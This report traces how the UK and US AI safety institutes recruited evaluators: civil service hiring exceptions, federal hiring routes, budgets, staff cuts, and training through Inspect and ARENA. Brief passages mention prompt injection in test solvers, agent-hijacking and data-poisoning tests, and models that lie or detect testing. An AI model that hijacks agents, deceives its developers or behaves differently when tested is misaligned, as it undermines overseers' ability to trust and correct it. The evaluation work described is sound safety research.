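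The institute's use of Exception 1, which covers temporary staff, is a little odd because DSIT's case rested on rare skills, which Exception 4 covers. But the choice was in line with general practice. Of the 461 requests about exceptions in the Civil Service Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025*, 180 used Exception 1 and only five used Exception 4. Officials may find it easier to demonstrate urgency than the absence of a skill.

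The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations, but doesn't name them. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One closely resembles the institute's case: it let the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's central technology team, bring in outside specialists at salaries above the threshold. Another let the Ministry of Defence take Australians on secondment for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. The ministry might well have got that approval without the institute's example, since it has little to do with AI pay. The 2025 list adds competition lawyers, school-improvement advisers and academics advising the Foreign Office.

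### Tests and interviews

An exception removes the competition, but the institute still tested people thoroughly. In a 2024 advert for engineers to build its testing platform, the AI Safety Institute asked for a CV and up to 500 words on why the applicant wanted to join and which technical projects the government most needed in the next few months. Candidates then faced some or all of six stages:

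1. a coding test, to finish within 72 hours
2. an initial interview
3. a technical test to do at home
4. a formal interview that went over the home test
5. a third-stage interview
6. a final interview

The institute considered applications as they arrived, so strong early candidates did not have to wait for the closing date. Its current process for technical roles is similar and involves a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.

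The institute probably could not complete this process in a week. The coding test alone might take three days, and government adds a criminal record check and sometimes security vetting. The Commission did not say how long the institute's hiring took before or after the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the class approvals saved. It also gave no source for the one-week industry norm, which is doubtful. That figure may describe how quickly a company can act once it has decided to hire someone.

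The tests resemble what an engineer would expect from a technology company. The civil service usually asks candidates for examples of set behaviours, such as "Seeing the Big Picture", and its interviewers often expect answers in a fixed format. The institute tells applicants, even for its non-technical jobs, that they don't have to use one. A programmer who has never worked in government is therefore at little disadvantage for not knowing its conventions.

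Nationality and residence rules still limited who could be hired. In 2024 most technical applicants had to be British, Irish, Commonwealth or settled European citizens, and DSIT could not sponsor visas for the senior software engineer job. The institute now says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Some posts also need vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level.

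### Secondments, fellowships and San Francisco

Secondment was useful for people whom DSIT could not employ directly. In its 2024 adverts, the institute invited applicants who did not meet the nationality rules to apply anyway, since it might be able to take them on secondment from their current employer or a third party. The posts lasted 12 to 24 months, and platform engineers had to work at least four days a week. Existing civil servants could join only on loan from their own departments.

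Secondees keep a job to go back to, which makes moving to government less risky. They are still subject to the Commission's £98,000 threshold, even when their home employer pays their whole salary. The institute seems to have relied less on secondees over time. DSIT's 2023 class approval was for secondments, while all 15 of the institute's appointments in the 2025 list were temporary jobs. Secondees whom the Commission approved individually would not appear in that list, so the shift may be smaller than it looks.

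The No. 10 Innovation Fellowships, which place technical experts in government teams, brought in at least one evaluator. In the No10 Innovation Fellows' *Testimonials*, Ollie Ilott, then the institute's director, describes a fellow in his cyber team who led what he called the world's first testing of a frontier AI system before its release. The fellow then led a project on spearphishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) and added several university-level hacking puzzles to the institute's tests. Ilott was helping to advertise the scheme and described only one person, though a single fellow with the right skills can help a small team a lot.

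In May 2024, the institute announced a San Francisco office that was due to open that summer, starting with a research director and a technical team, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The institute did not say how many people it would hire or for which roles.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone ever worked in the San Francisco office. The institute's careers page, updated since Geoffrey Irving left in 2026, offers a London office or desks in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol, and does not mention San Francisco. The institute may have had a few people in California and later withdrawn them. More probably, the office never became a significant place to recruit, because an institute competing for American researchers would have had good reason to advertise it.

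### Did the exceptions weaken openness?

The obvious objection to this is that a public employer should not choose its staff privately. The taskforce found many of its first recruits through personal networks, and the law requires open competition so that people outside such networks get a chance.

The objection became political in the summer of 2024, when newly elected ministers faced a row over appointments by exception across government. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request reported that the department had made 13 such appointments in July and three in August. The department said this number was typical and that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. A second *Response* (2024) listed the jobs. Five were technical posts at the institute, and another was Emily Middleton's post as director general, one of the disputed appointments.

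The Civil Service Commission (2024) reviewed the appointments by exception that departments had made that summer without needing its approval, but did not reopen individual decisions. It found fewer than usual and was largely satisfied with how departments had handled them. Some departments had not fully justified an appointment or its length, and some had no central record. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* reports that the only two breaches were minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. The Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 52% of organisations had fully carried out the review's recommendations and the rest had partly done so.

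The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, replied that the regulator had helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. As safeguards, the Commission limits the number of posts, sets the conditions and checks the reports. It also publishes appointments at or above the pay threshold. It lists those made under class approvals every six months and the exceptions it approves itself every month, according to its *Exceptions* page.

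These safeguards protect standards better than they protect openness. The two kinds of interview and the coding test make it unlikely that the institute hired anyone who could not do the job. But the published list of appointees does not show who never heard about the posts, and it omits people whose names the Commission withholds for confidentiality.

The Commission also seldom refuses requests to appoint someone by exception. In 2024–25 departments made 126 such requests at or above the pay threshold. The Commission approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and rejected none. It may be lenient, or departments may drop weak cases before submitting them. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reports 442 requests of all kinds from January to November 2025, slightly fewer than a year earlier. That is only mildly reassuring, because one class approval can cover many appointments.

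Some of the institute's appointments also fit less well with DSIT's original argument that it needed AI skills the government did not have. The 15 people in the 2025 list include a chief information security officer and a technical programme manager, and other departments fill similar jobs. The institute's roles may have been unusual, but the list gives only job titles.

In practice the institute was more open than the law required. It advertised several of these jobs publicly, including the platform engineers' posts and the one in DSIT's *UX Engineer*, and labelled them "Temporary (not fair and open)". Outsiders could apply, but they had no guarantee that the best candidate would get the job. They probably also had no right to complain to the Commission, which hears outside applicants' complaints only about open competitions.

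## Hiring for the US institute under federal rules

When the US institute got its first director in February 2024, its UK counterpart already had 23 technical researchers. The US institute had to recruit from the same small pool of candidates with far less money, and federal rules excluded many of them. A year later, a new administration was preparing to dismiss recent recruits across NIST, the institute's parent agency.

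### The first appointments

The first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide. VentureBeat described her as a "driving force" behind President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST much of its AI testing work. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer. Rumman Chowdhury, whose departure from the UK institute had become public that week, approved of the choice because she thought the job needed a scientist.

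NIST announced five more leaders on 16 April 2024, and the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described their duties and previous jobs. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, would design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. Mara Quintero Campbell, who had managed operations for 300 staff elsewhere in the department, became chief of staff and acting chief operating officer. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, directed an AI division at the University of Southern California. Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, would advise the institute and deal with civil society groups. Mark Latonero came from the White House to handle international work.

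Of these five, only Christiano had worked for a company that built frontier models. He had also founded the nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR, and had advised the UK taskforce.

The institute did not announce its technical staff in the same way, so outsiders have to estimate how many it had at the end of 2024. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a late 2025 report from the legal think tank LawAI, put its total staff at "slightly over 20", including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. A federal hiring freeze had restricted recruitment for much of 2025, so the institute probably had at least 20 people when the year began, and might have had a few more if some resigned during the year. Either way, it was much smaller than the UK institute, which by then had roughly 50 technical staff alone.

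The Center for AI Policy wrote in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. The group was campaigning against cuts at the time and gave no figures, but its claim is plausible because the government had only just begun this kind of work.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

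In March 2024, a month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process in secret. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had reportedly chosen him herself.

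The evidence for a staff revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It quoted no objector by name and did not say how many people were threatening to leave. It published before hearing back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. When the appointment went ahead in April, neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) mentioned resignations.

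Some unease at NIST would have been understandable, though. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties had complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without announcing a competition. They were particularly worried about a partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism, and wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential". Christiano had also said on a podcast in 2023 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people, and a "50/50" chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level. SiliconANGLE's headline called him a "doomer", without mentioning that the second estimate was conditional on AI reaching human level.

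Christiano's defenders mostly pointed to his expertise. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that the executive order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Kaushik thought the quick hire should be celebrated, because the order's deadlines required it. But he sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to test for hypothetical risks. He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would drive the best of them away.

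After the announcement, Axios quoted two more supporters of Christiano's appointment. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, said he was exactly the calibre of expert the institute needed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the appointment as a sign that the department would handle AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way".

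These endorsements are persuasive about Christiano's competence, which the reported objections had not disputed, but they do less to answer the worry about his impartiality. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may read too much into an ambiguous result, but may also try harder to find a real danger. Publishing the tests and their results would have been the best way to reassure sceptics at NIST.

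### A budget of $10 million

The institute had no money of its own when Kelly took charge. Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate", because the president had created the work by executive order and Congress had not funded it. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute, about 0.6% of NIST's annual budget of just over $1.6 billion. In April Axios reported that NIST was still short of money and had asked Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of the order.

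Chowdhury contrasted the US institute's position with the $100 million available to its UK counterpart. The Americans had about a tenth as much, but the UK's money covered more than one year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, showed a similar gap in annual budgets, with the US body allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

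This severely limited how many evaluators the institute could employ. NIST's December 2025 notice *Apply on USAJobs* offered a research scientist $120,579 to $195,200. At the middle of that range, 20 people would cost about $3.2 million a year in salaries, before benefits, computing and contractors. A technical team of 100, like the one the UK institute had by 2026, would cost almost $16 million. The US institute therefore could not have matched the size of the UK team, even with plenty of candidates and simple hiring rules.

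The Department of Homeland Security hired faster than the institute. According to LawAI, it recruited roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 hiring drive. Most were hired to help the department use AI, so they came from a wider pool than evaluators did. But the drive shows that a department with enough money could recruit technical staff quickly under federal rules.

### Citizenship, clearances and company shares

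The December 2025 job was open only to US citizens. That rules out much of the field, since most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad, according to LawAI, and many have not become citizens. The UK institute now hires people of almost any nationality for technical roles.

Some work also requires a security clearance, which only citizens can get. LawAI reported that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, while a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. The government's standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage candidates, especially in Silicon Valley.

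Recruits from AI companies may also have much of their wealth in shares or stock options. A federal employee who tests a company's models while owning part of it has a conflict of interest. Selling the shares might mean giving up a large future gain, and some restrictions continue after the person leaves government. Joining the institute may therefore cost these recruits much more than the difference in salaries.

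The US institute was more flexible about location. Its successor, CAISI, has offices in Washington and San Francisco, and the December job was available in either city, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic could join without moving across the country.

### Routes into the institute

A federal agency normally fills a job by advertising it, rating and ranking the applicants, and giving preference to military veterans. This is slow enough that a good machine-learning engineer may accept another offer before it ends. Where candidates are scarce, NIST can avoid the ranking by using direct-hire authority, which lets it appoint any qualified applicant. This saves time, as the UK's class approvals do, but NIST still has to advertise the job.

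LawAI compared several other hiring routes, paying particular attention to speed and short appointments because it wanted to know how quickly the government could bring in AI experts during an emergency.

| Route | Who can use it | Speed | Pay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | Eligible applicants | Often months | Agency's scale | Ranking and veterans' preference |
| Direct hire | Qualified applicants in shortage occupations | Faster, because there is no ranking | Agency's scale | Agency must advertise and show a shortage |
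| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3–6 months, up to a year | Negotiable; the lender can pay it all | Two years, with one extension of up to two more; no loans from companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer | Potentially quick, but internal reviews can cause delays | Up to about $163,000 in 2025, or unpaid | Cannot do regular employees' work |
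| Schedule A, a group of exceptions to competitive hiring | Varies | Usually weeks or months | General federal scale | Some appointments last only 30–60 days, or 130 days a year |

Borrowing staff suits an institute with little money, because a university or nonprofit can keep paying its employee's salary and a charity can cover the cost. METR and Redwood Research could probably lend evaluators this way, but Anthropic could not, because the law excludes companies, even public benefit corporations. The borrowed employee can lead a project but cannot supervise federal staff, and the lender can end the loan at any time. Charitable funding might also have been awkward after the row over Christiano, since many AI safety donors had links to effective altruism.

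Consultants can come from AI companies and can stay on their company's payroll if they take no government pay. This solves the salary problem but makes the conflict of interest worse. Hiring consultants is also a poor way to staff an evaluation team, because federal rules bar them from doing the work of regular employees or filling in during staff shortages.

NIST's December 2025 call for recruits, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, also lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. These let researchers contribute without becoming federal employees. The call does not specify pay, duration or set-up time.

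CAISI seems to recruit its own technical staff mainly by direct hire into term appointments. Its adverts allow extensions of up to four years without another competition, which is longer than the UK institute's 24-month appointments but still not permanent.

### One advert in detail

NIST used direct hire to advertise for research engineers and scientists on CAISI's Agent Security team, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents or corrupt the data they learn from. It justified direct hire by citing a "severe shortage of candidates".

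The job was open at two grades, ZP-IV and ZP-V, on NIST's own pay system. The December research scientist post, which paid up to $195,200, covered the same two grades. For the lower one, an applicant needed a year of specialised experience in at least one of three areas:

- building software that evaluates, deploys or trains AI systems
- research on deep learning or on attacks against machine-learning models
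- finding, studying or reducing cybersecurity threats

That year of experience had to be at a level equivalent to GS-12 on the general federal scale, one NIST grade below the job. The higher grade required a year at GS-14 level, with more advanced expertise. Applicants also had to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, which are standard requirements for federal IT jobs.

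A degree did not count towards these requirements, but unpaid experience did, which could help a self-taught researcher with a good record of independent projects. LawAI had warned that government hiring filters often overlook such people because they lack advanced degrees or long résumés. In this case, NIST read only the first two pages of a résumé. It also included four optional, unscored questions and asked applicants to certify that they had not used AI to write their answers.

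NIST's human resources office would check each application and forward all those that met the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, without ranking them. Displaced federal employees could get priority if they scored 85 or more. The chosen candidate had to pass a drug test, and also had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

A new hire might also have to serve a one-year trial period. At the end, NIST had to dismiss the employee unless it certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The criteria included performance, conduct, the agency's needs and the efficiency of the federal service. An evaluator who did excellent work could therefore lose the job because priorities had changed or because nobody had completed the certification.

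Unlike this advert, NIST's advert for a specialist in cyber-attacks required a security clearance. Applicants had to already hold a current Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, as well as a degree with substantial computing or mathematics content. Direct hire could do little to widen the pool of candidates, because almost everyone with such a clearance and degree already worked for the government or one of its contractors. In a third advert, for someone to evaluate biological AI models, NIST required no clearance but expected many scientific publications even at the lower grade.

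### The cuts of February 2025

President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but Kelly announced her departure in early February. She said in her parting statement that no other group in the US government had comparable technical skill or subject expertise (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). A few days later, the government left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the AI summit in Paris.

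Reports of mass dismissals at NIST appeared on 19 February. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the agency was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programmes. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

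The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss than other federal staff. Probation typically covers the first year or two in a job and can also apply to recently promoted employees. The institute had done most of its hiring within the past year, and Meyer reported that most of its staff were still on probation. Its successful recruiting in 2024 therefore left it more exposed to the cuts than an older NIST laboratory might have been.

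On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number first reported, according to Axios (2025). None of the 73 were technical staff, and 42 worked in the semiconductor offices. The other 31 may have included some of the institute's administrators, but the cuts did not remove its evaluators, despite early reports that they would gut the institute.

Some staff may have resigned during those two weeks or soon afterwards. They had skills that companies wanted, and many had taken a pay cut for a job that suddenly looked insecure. Kelly's departure is the only one from this period that is clearly documented in public sources.

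A year earlier, Chowdhury had told VentureBeat that NIST's staff were federal employees and so not "at the whims of whoever is in power". This was roughly right for the technical staff, though only after two weeks of uncertainty, but not for the institute's later directors.

### CAISI's recruitment

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI. The administration's AI Action Plan then gave it 17 tasks, ranging from security research to assessing foreign AI systems. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff to do this work.

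A hiring round began that December. The research scientist vacancy opened on 4 December, but NIST's notice about it is dated 19 December, just before Christmas and ten days before the deadline. The same day, NIST published its wider call for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cybersecurity experts. It described CAISI as a "startup within government", presumably to appeal to people who would not normally consider a federal job.

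Other adverts in CAISI's name covered several teams. NIST sought a "Member of Technical Staff", a job title common at AI companies, to develop new evaluations and track foreign competition. It also advertised a direct-hire post for a scientist to study AI systems in real-world settings.

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI later urged policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. But its allocation was still $10 million in November, so after inflation CAISI was trying to expand on less money than it had in 2024.

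CAISI also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a former Anthropic researcher and dropped him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quoted an official who said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Fall's resignation on 20 July, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting director, according to CyberScoop.

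By October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. If the centre still had slightly over 20 staff, that would be more than a tenth of them. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* tells applicants that the centre reports directly to NIST's director, but two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

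Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring more influence and money. Applicants also had a more immediate reason to doubt that their work would be published. The December 2025 vacancy listed research papers for publication among the team's products, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

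It is unclear how many people the hiring round added. The Associated Press mentioned departures and still described the centre as "tiny" in November 2026, so any growth was probably modest.

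## What the job adverts asked for and how training programmes began to teach it

The UK taskforce's first request for AI specialists, in June 2023, listed hardly any skills. According to a comment under *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (ojorgensen, 2023), two of the questions on its online form were which technical projects the government most needed to do in the next few months to advance AI safety, and what the applicant wanted to do to drive them forward. Someone new to the field could hardly have answered either. A year later the institute was publishing long lists of skills, some of which a course could teach, and in September 2024 the London bootcamp ARENA added a week on evaluation.

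### What the institute asked for

The government wanted engineers from the start. In autumn 2023 Computer Weekly described a taskforce vacancy for someone to build tools when the team could not find good enough existing software. In early 2024 a notice on Wired-Gov, a site that republishes government announcements, listed ten jobs at the new institute, none of them obviously for a beginner. Five were to lead teams, including the one testing whether AI models could carry out cyber-attacks. The other five were for a research scientist, a research engineer, a software engineer and two specialists in user interfaces.

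The research engineer job in evaluations was the closest to what ARENA later taught. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Engineer* advert, the engineer would work with scientists on tests in one of five areas, including cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry, and AI systems that act by themselves. The engineer would also run other researchers' evaluations and scale up the institute's own. Another copy, AISI's *Research Engineer*, gives a deadline of 14 June 2024. (AISI abbreviates both the institute's old name and its current one.) The first requirement was excellent knowledge of "training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" the latest models.

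Scaffolding is the software that lets a language model act as an agent. It passes the model's commands to a computer and handles errors, such as a command that never finishes. A competent programmer can learn to write simple scaffolding or a basic evaluation task in a few days. Learning to run a test pipeline, the software that manages many attempts at once, is not much harder at a small scale.

Other requirements took far longer to meet. Applicants needed substantial experience in a similar role and had to have played a significant part in earlier software projects. They also had to judge when code must be solid enough to support several experiments and when rough code is enough to test an idea. Engineers mostly learn this from their mistakes on real projects. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's advert for a more senior version of the job, *Senior Research Engineer (AI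 Safety Institute)*, asked for at least four years' experience.

Formal academic training was less important. In *Research Scientist / Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, published on 24 June 2024, AISI looked for people with some of a long list of skills, including statistics and hands-on experience of fine-tuning language models. A PhD or prominent conference papers were only "nice-to-have", as was having worked with a team at one of the top three AI labs.

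Three days earlier, DSIT had advertised for senior software engineers to build the institute's evaluation software and AI agents. Applicants needed significant experience in areas such as interface design, infrastructure or security engineering, but not extensive knowledge of AI models. A course on evaluation would have helped them understand the job, but probably would not have decided whether they were hired.

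The institute mentioned evaluation more explicitly in its adverts after changing its name in February 2025. AISI advertised for research engineers to join its post-training team, which tries to get the best possible performance out of a model so that the institute's tests do not underestimate it. Half of the team built agents and the other half fine-tuned models. "Model evaluations knowledge" was one of nine required areas, along with knowledge of AI safety research, writing code efficiently, and the ability to learn through coaching. The advert covered both junior and senior posts. A bootcamp graduate could therefore point to a course that matched several of the criteria, but the institute also wanted experience of machine-learning research or engineering, or long experience in software.

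Specialists in dangerous fields needed skills that no AI course teaches. In its *Cyber Security researcher* advert, also published after the change of name, AISI asked for experience in at least one area such as penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), finding and fixing software flaws, or taking part in hacking contests. A hobbyist could enter these contests without a degree or an employer, but becoming good enough to design difficult puzzles for an AI model takes years. Laboratory experience is even harder to get informally. The institute expected few applicants to be expert in both machine learning and a field like biology, and encouraged people with either kind of expertise to apply.

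| Job | What a short course could teach | What took years |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, evaluations (spring 2024) | Prompting, scaffolding and evaluating language models | Research engineering and significant work on software projects |
| Senior software engineer (June 2024) | Optional knowledge of AI models | Interfaces, infrastructure, security or engineering management |
| Research engineer, post-training (after February 2025) | Knowledge of evaluations, building simple agents | Machine-learning research or extensive software engineering |
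| Cyber security researcher (after February 2025) | How to test an AI agent on a puzzle | Penetration testing, finding software flaws or designing hacking contests |

The institute did not sort its requirements this way, and a quick learner might dispute a few of the entries. But the table suggests that a short course could most help experienced engineers who were new to language models. An engineer who had spent five years building software for a bank, for example, lacked only the skills in the middle column. A new graduate lacked the skills in both columns, and a short course could teach only those in the middle one.

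### Practising with the institute's tools

In 2023 outsiders could already practise with free evaluation software from OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI. The UK institute released its own free software, Inspect, in spring 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announced on 10 May that anyone could use it, and named start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as likely users. AISI dates its own post about the release to 21 April, so some people may have had the software earlier.

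An Inspect task has three main parts. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024), a beginner's blog post, explains them using an AI tool that turns plain English into database queries:

1. The dataset pairs each request, such as one for a region's sales figures, with the query that the model should produce.
2. The solver controls what happens during the test. It might simply send the request to the model, or it might first add some malicious text, or ask the model to check its own answer.
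3. The scorer compares the model's answer with the correct one. If many different answers could be right, as with a paragraph of text, a second language model can do the grading.

Someone who learned Inspect at home was learning software that the institute's evaluators used every day. In November 2024 the institute released Inspect Evals, dozens of ready-made evaluations that it had built with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that tests of AI agents had been slow and complicated to set up, but users could now run them with a single command. A beginner could then read the code to see how the test worked, change part of it, and run it again. Allaire also invited outsiders to add evaluations, as more than a dozen users had already done.

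On 5 November 2024 AISI launched a bounty for outsiders to build evaluations of how well AI models could carry out risky tasks on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolding that made agents more capable. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. Those who went on to build an evaluation got regular feedback and £2,000 for computing costs.

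The institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished evaluation that met its criteria, based on a rate of £100 to £200 per hour of development. That implies roughly 30 to 75 hours of work, if the cheaper evaluations also earned the lower rate. The institute published a template and a standard for these evaluations, held two question-and-answer sessions, and offered to match applicants who had similar ideas. It extended the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December because of "higher-than-expected interest", but did not say how many people had applied.

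The blogger, a beginner, heard about the bounty two days before the deadline, while taking an AI safety course from BlueDot Impact. Inspect was easy to install, and the sample test ran until it hit a usage limit after 100 questions. The blogger cut the number to five and read the logs, but felt "a little less confident about what a good eval would look like". On rereading the rules, the blogger realised that the first stage required an idea for an evaluation rather than code. Testing whether attackers could misuse AI database tools seemed promising, but several companies already offered such tests. At the end of the post, the blogger still had more reading to do and had not submitted an entry.

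This is only one person's experience, but it fits the adverts. The software was the easy part, and free tools had made it easier, but people still needed experience or a good teacher to choose something worth measuring and to know how many questions would be enough.

Contributors to Inspect Evals learned some of this from the people who reviewed their code. Arcadia Impact had managed the collection through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce since January 2025, under contract to the UK institute (Arcadia Impact, 2025). One contributor, Anthony Duong, submitted six changes and said the reviewers' suggestions helped with learning. Another, a software engineer named Pranshu, reported a deeper understanding of evaluation software. Arcadia had requested these statements to support an appeal for $50,000, so the statements are unlikely to represent contributors who gave up.

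Some contributors went on to paid work. Matt Fisher, an engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, joined the taskforce as a volunteer in July 2024 and was working for it under contract by January 2025. Official tests could also draw on volunteers' code. A member of the UK institute's technical staff told Arcadia that CAISI, the US institute's successor, had based its version of a set of hacking puzzles on the code in Inspect Evals.

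Supervising all this work was expensive. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the UK institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but the contract covered only 1.2. Users at both governments' institutes complained about evaluations that crashed or gave wrong results without warning, which forced them to repeat the checks themselves. Through the contract, the government funded work that taught people evaluation, but it was paying for software maintenance, and the learning was a by-product.

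Inspect became useful well beyond the institute. By 2026, according to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to it, and the companion collection held over 200 evaluations. Apollo Research had replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR had built its testing platform on it. Learning Inspect therefore prepared people for jobs at nonprofits as well as in government. The institute also published an engineering playbook, partly for individual researchers running their first evaluation.

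Contributing to the collection later became harder. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the description of a recent version of the software, the project accepts code only from contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a problem and upload the records that demonstrate it. The work of reviewing strangers' code is a likely reason, since the maintainers were already stretched in 2025. Finding faults in an existing test is still useful practice, but it teaches less about designing one.

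Public work like this could also help with a job application. The more recent advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team working on model transparency, asked for a record of good work, which could include blog posts and other public contributions as well as technical publications. It also asked for the ability to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. The 2024 adverts had asked engineers to build agents but not to manage them.

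### ARENA adds a week

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) invited applications for a four-week course, starting in January 2024, to prepare people for full-time careers as research engineers (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023). That cohort had 11 participants. In July 2024 ARENA announced a longer course for September, which still aimed to prepare people for technical work on alignment.

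About 350 people applied for the 33 places on the September course, according to ARENA. Ten of those admitted had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years. They already had the kind of experience the UK institute wanted from senior engineers, though not necessarily in research. The course now lasted five weeks, so the organisers could add a week on evaluation without dropping reinforcement learning or the study of networks' internals.

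The evaluation week ran from 16 to 22 September. Participants began with threat modelling, working out how an AI system might cause harm and which abilities it would need. An evaluator who skips this step may precisely measure something that does not matter. For example, someone worried about an AI model deceiving its developers has to decide whether to measure how often it lies, how well it lies, or whether it detects that it is being tested.

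Participants then wrote software that used a language model to generate multiple-choice questions. A model can produce hundreds of questions in minutes, but many are repetitive or faulty, so the test writer also has to filter them. Participants also learned to run tests in Inspect, which had been public for only four months, and to build an agent and improve its scaffolding.

These topics closely match the adverts of spring 2024. The research engineer's specification included scaffolding, prompting and evaluating, and Inspect was the institute's own tool. But METR and AI companies were also building and testing agents, so the match does not show that ARENA designed the week for one employer.

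The organisers said they added the week because evaluation had become "a crucial field of AI safety" and they knew of no good materials for teaching it. They did not mention government vacancies. Hiring may have helped make the field crucial, but evaluation jobs were increasing quickly at AI companies as well as in governance. When ARENA advertised its next course in early 2025, it named Apollo Research, Anthropic and METR as employers of its former students. It first included the UK institute in that list in its June 2025 call for applications.

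Neither reason fully explains the timing, because evaluation was already important in 2023 and good teaching materials were presumably just as scarce then. Inspect's release in spring 2024 may have helped by giving ARENA a free, documented tool that professional evaluators used. The organisers did not say that this influenced them, and they could have built exercises on other free software. Inspect was still the institute's clearest contribution to the course, though its vacancies may also have had some effect.

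### How well the first week worked

Only 12 of the 33 participants completed the feedback form on the evaluation week. They rated it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 out of 7 for usefulness. These scores are fairly lukewarm. The enjoyment score is equivalent to 7 out of 10, while participants gave the exercises across the whole course 8.5 out of 10. The 21 people who did not respond may have been happier or may have lost interest.

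The most common complaint was bugs in the code, which are hard to avoid in new material. Participants preferred the threat modelling and the tests of dangerous abilities in agents. The organisers concluded they should spend less time writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the infrastructure for running evaluations. That would bring the week closer to the work in the institute's engineering jobs, although the organisers based the decision on what participants had found valuable.

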